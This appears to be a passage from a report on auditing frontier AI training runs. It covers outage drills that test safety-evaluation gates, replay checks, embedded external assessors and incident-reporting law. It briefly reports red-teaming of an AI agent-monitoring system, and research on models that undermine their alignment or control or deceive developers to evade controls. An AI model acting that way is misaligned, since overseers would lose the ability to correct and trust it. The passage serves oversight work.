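- **Accepting small differences.** *TAO* (2025) sets a separate tolerance for each type of operation. If the results differ by more, the two sides narrow the dispute down to a single operation and check that one. Training software can keep its normal speed, but an error within the tolerance will pass.

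An auditor who can use the same type of GPU as the company should prefer exact comparison. The alternatives matter if a disaster has destroyed the cluster and only other types of GPU are available.

ByteDance has made replay work at large scale, but only on its own jobs and only after something has looked wrong. OPEN-1B is open to outsiders, but it used only 48 GPUs. No outside auditor is publicly known to have replayed any part of a frontier run.

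### Rehearsing a loss

The fourth test is a drill. Instead of reading about past failures, the auditor causes one and watches what happens:

1. Start a small run with the same software as the main one, and schedule a safety evaluation partway through.
2. Cut off the training and evaluation machines without warning. Repeat the drill with the cut at different moments: between the save and the launch, between the launch and the result, and after the result but before the signature.
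3. Restart the run and let it pass the step at which the evaluation fell due. The gate should launch the evaluation again, or stop training when the deadline passes.
4. Try to release the untested checkpoint. The gate should refuse.
5. Check that the run record lists the loss, the restart, the new machines and the missing result.

The drill should follow a written schedule so that others can repeat it. In Aljbab and Barrak's tests, the schedule gave the time, target and type of every fault, and a small program then killed the chosen process.

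Meta's test on 98,000 GPUs showed that deliberately causing failures uncovers problems that planning misses. Outsiders can also find weaknesses in monitoring. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

None of the companies discussed here has published results from a drill that tested whether a safety evaluation survives an outage. Such a drill would be among the cheapest ways to improve the evidence, since a few dozen GPUs would be enough.

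A drill tests only the failures somebody thought of. Killing processes won't reproduce silent corruption or a machine that runs slowly. People also behave better when they know someone is watching, and a small test run puts nobody under pressure to recover lost time. The company can reduce these problems by holding some drills unannounced. It can also have the auditor follow what happens after a real failure, since the wait would be short at eight interruptions a day.

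### Records written by the company under audit

All four tests use material from the company, which could have written false entries from the beginning. Linked fingerprints would preserve those entries perfectly.

The best approach is to use records that the training team doesn't control. A cloud provider or electricity supplier can confirm how much computing took place. If only the evaluators hold the key used to sign results, the training team can't forge a missing one. After the company commits to its record of the run, the auditor can pick stretches at random and replay them exactly. Any invented stretch the auditor picks will fail, so to pass, the company must have computed nearly everything it claims.

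It is easier for a company to leave something out than to fake it. For example, it could train a second version of the model on another cluster and never mention it. Reconciling chip-hours would catch this only if the audit covered all of the company's clusters, which would make it much larger. Employees may be a better source. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, includes attestation and discussions with employees among the protocols for its outside assessors.

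### Who can audit now, and what they may publish

Secrecy limits outside audits more than mathematics does. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for verifying compliance with rules on large training runs, notes that developers would probably refuse to reveal their data, weights and settings, all of which an auditor needs to replay a run. One solution is to bring the auditor inside the company, as two leading developers began to do in late 2026.

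Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives the details. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

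Early results show that such access lets an outside assessor disagree with a company in public, but that readers may not see all the evidence. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

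An audit of a training run could face the same difficulty. Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive information, and the second and third tests rely almost entirely on both. The auditor might be able to publish only that the figures matched.

OpenAI's four assessors are Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They are to examine the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Two of them have described their terms:

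| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months | Six weeks, from early December 2026 |
| Subject | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or control | How well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
| Access | Training, evaluations and internal deployment, within agreed limits | A handful of models, selected evaluations, many transcripts of earlier runs, and safety case documents |
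| Publication | May explain the conditions and limits of its work | OpenAI may request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) puts its team at six people. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from Transluce, states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for further access. Transluce takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts the pilot with the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026)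 reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

The subjects Apollo and Transluce examine do not include hardware failures or restarts. Either organization could still find a missed evaluation, especially in transcripts of earlier runs. But an unfinished checkpoint is an internal-only model, so under Transluce's terms a finding about one would probably go only to the committee.

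Access during training is still an improvement. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A final test can't reveal a skipped mid-run evaluation either. Assessors still have to negotiate what they may see. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) noted that no standards yet existed for their access or reporting. A company that wanted its restarts audited could add the run record to the agreed scope.

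### Whether a company has to report a missed evaluation

Laws in the European Union and California require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. These laws would not normally cover a missed evaluation or a corrupted run, because they define incidents mainly by the resulting harm.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

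- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU code of practice also counts serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model as reportable incidents, and gives companies two to 15 days to file a first report, depending on the type. A data-centre fire doesn't qualify, since the model did not cause it. A corrupted checkpoint that nobody uses doesn't qualify either. If a company released a corrupted model and someone died as a result, it would have to report the death, and the run record would help establish the cause.

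California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires a report within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident". The Act defines four kinds. Three involve actual harm: injury or death after someone tampers with or steals the weights, injury or death after developers lose control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The reporting requirement therefore doesn't cover an evaluation that a scheduler failed to launch.

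Other duties come closer, such as the review of a company's own safety framework under the EU code. California's law bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their published frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company that promised an evaluation every 5,000 steps, skipped one and then declared full compliance could be in breach. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a company that never noticed the gap might escape a penalty. That defence would be much harder to use if the company's own run record listed the evaluation's launch and the fire but no result.
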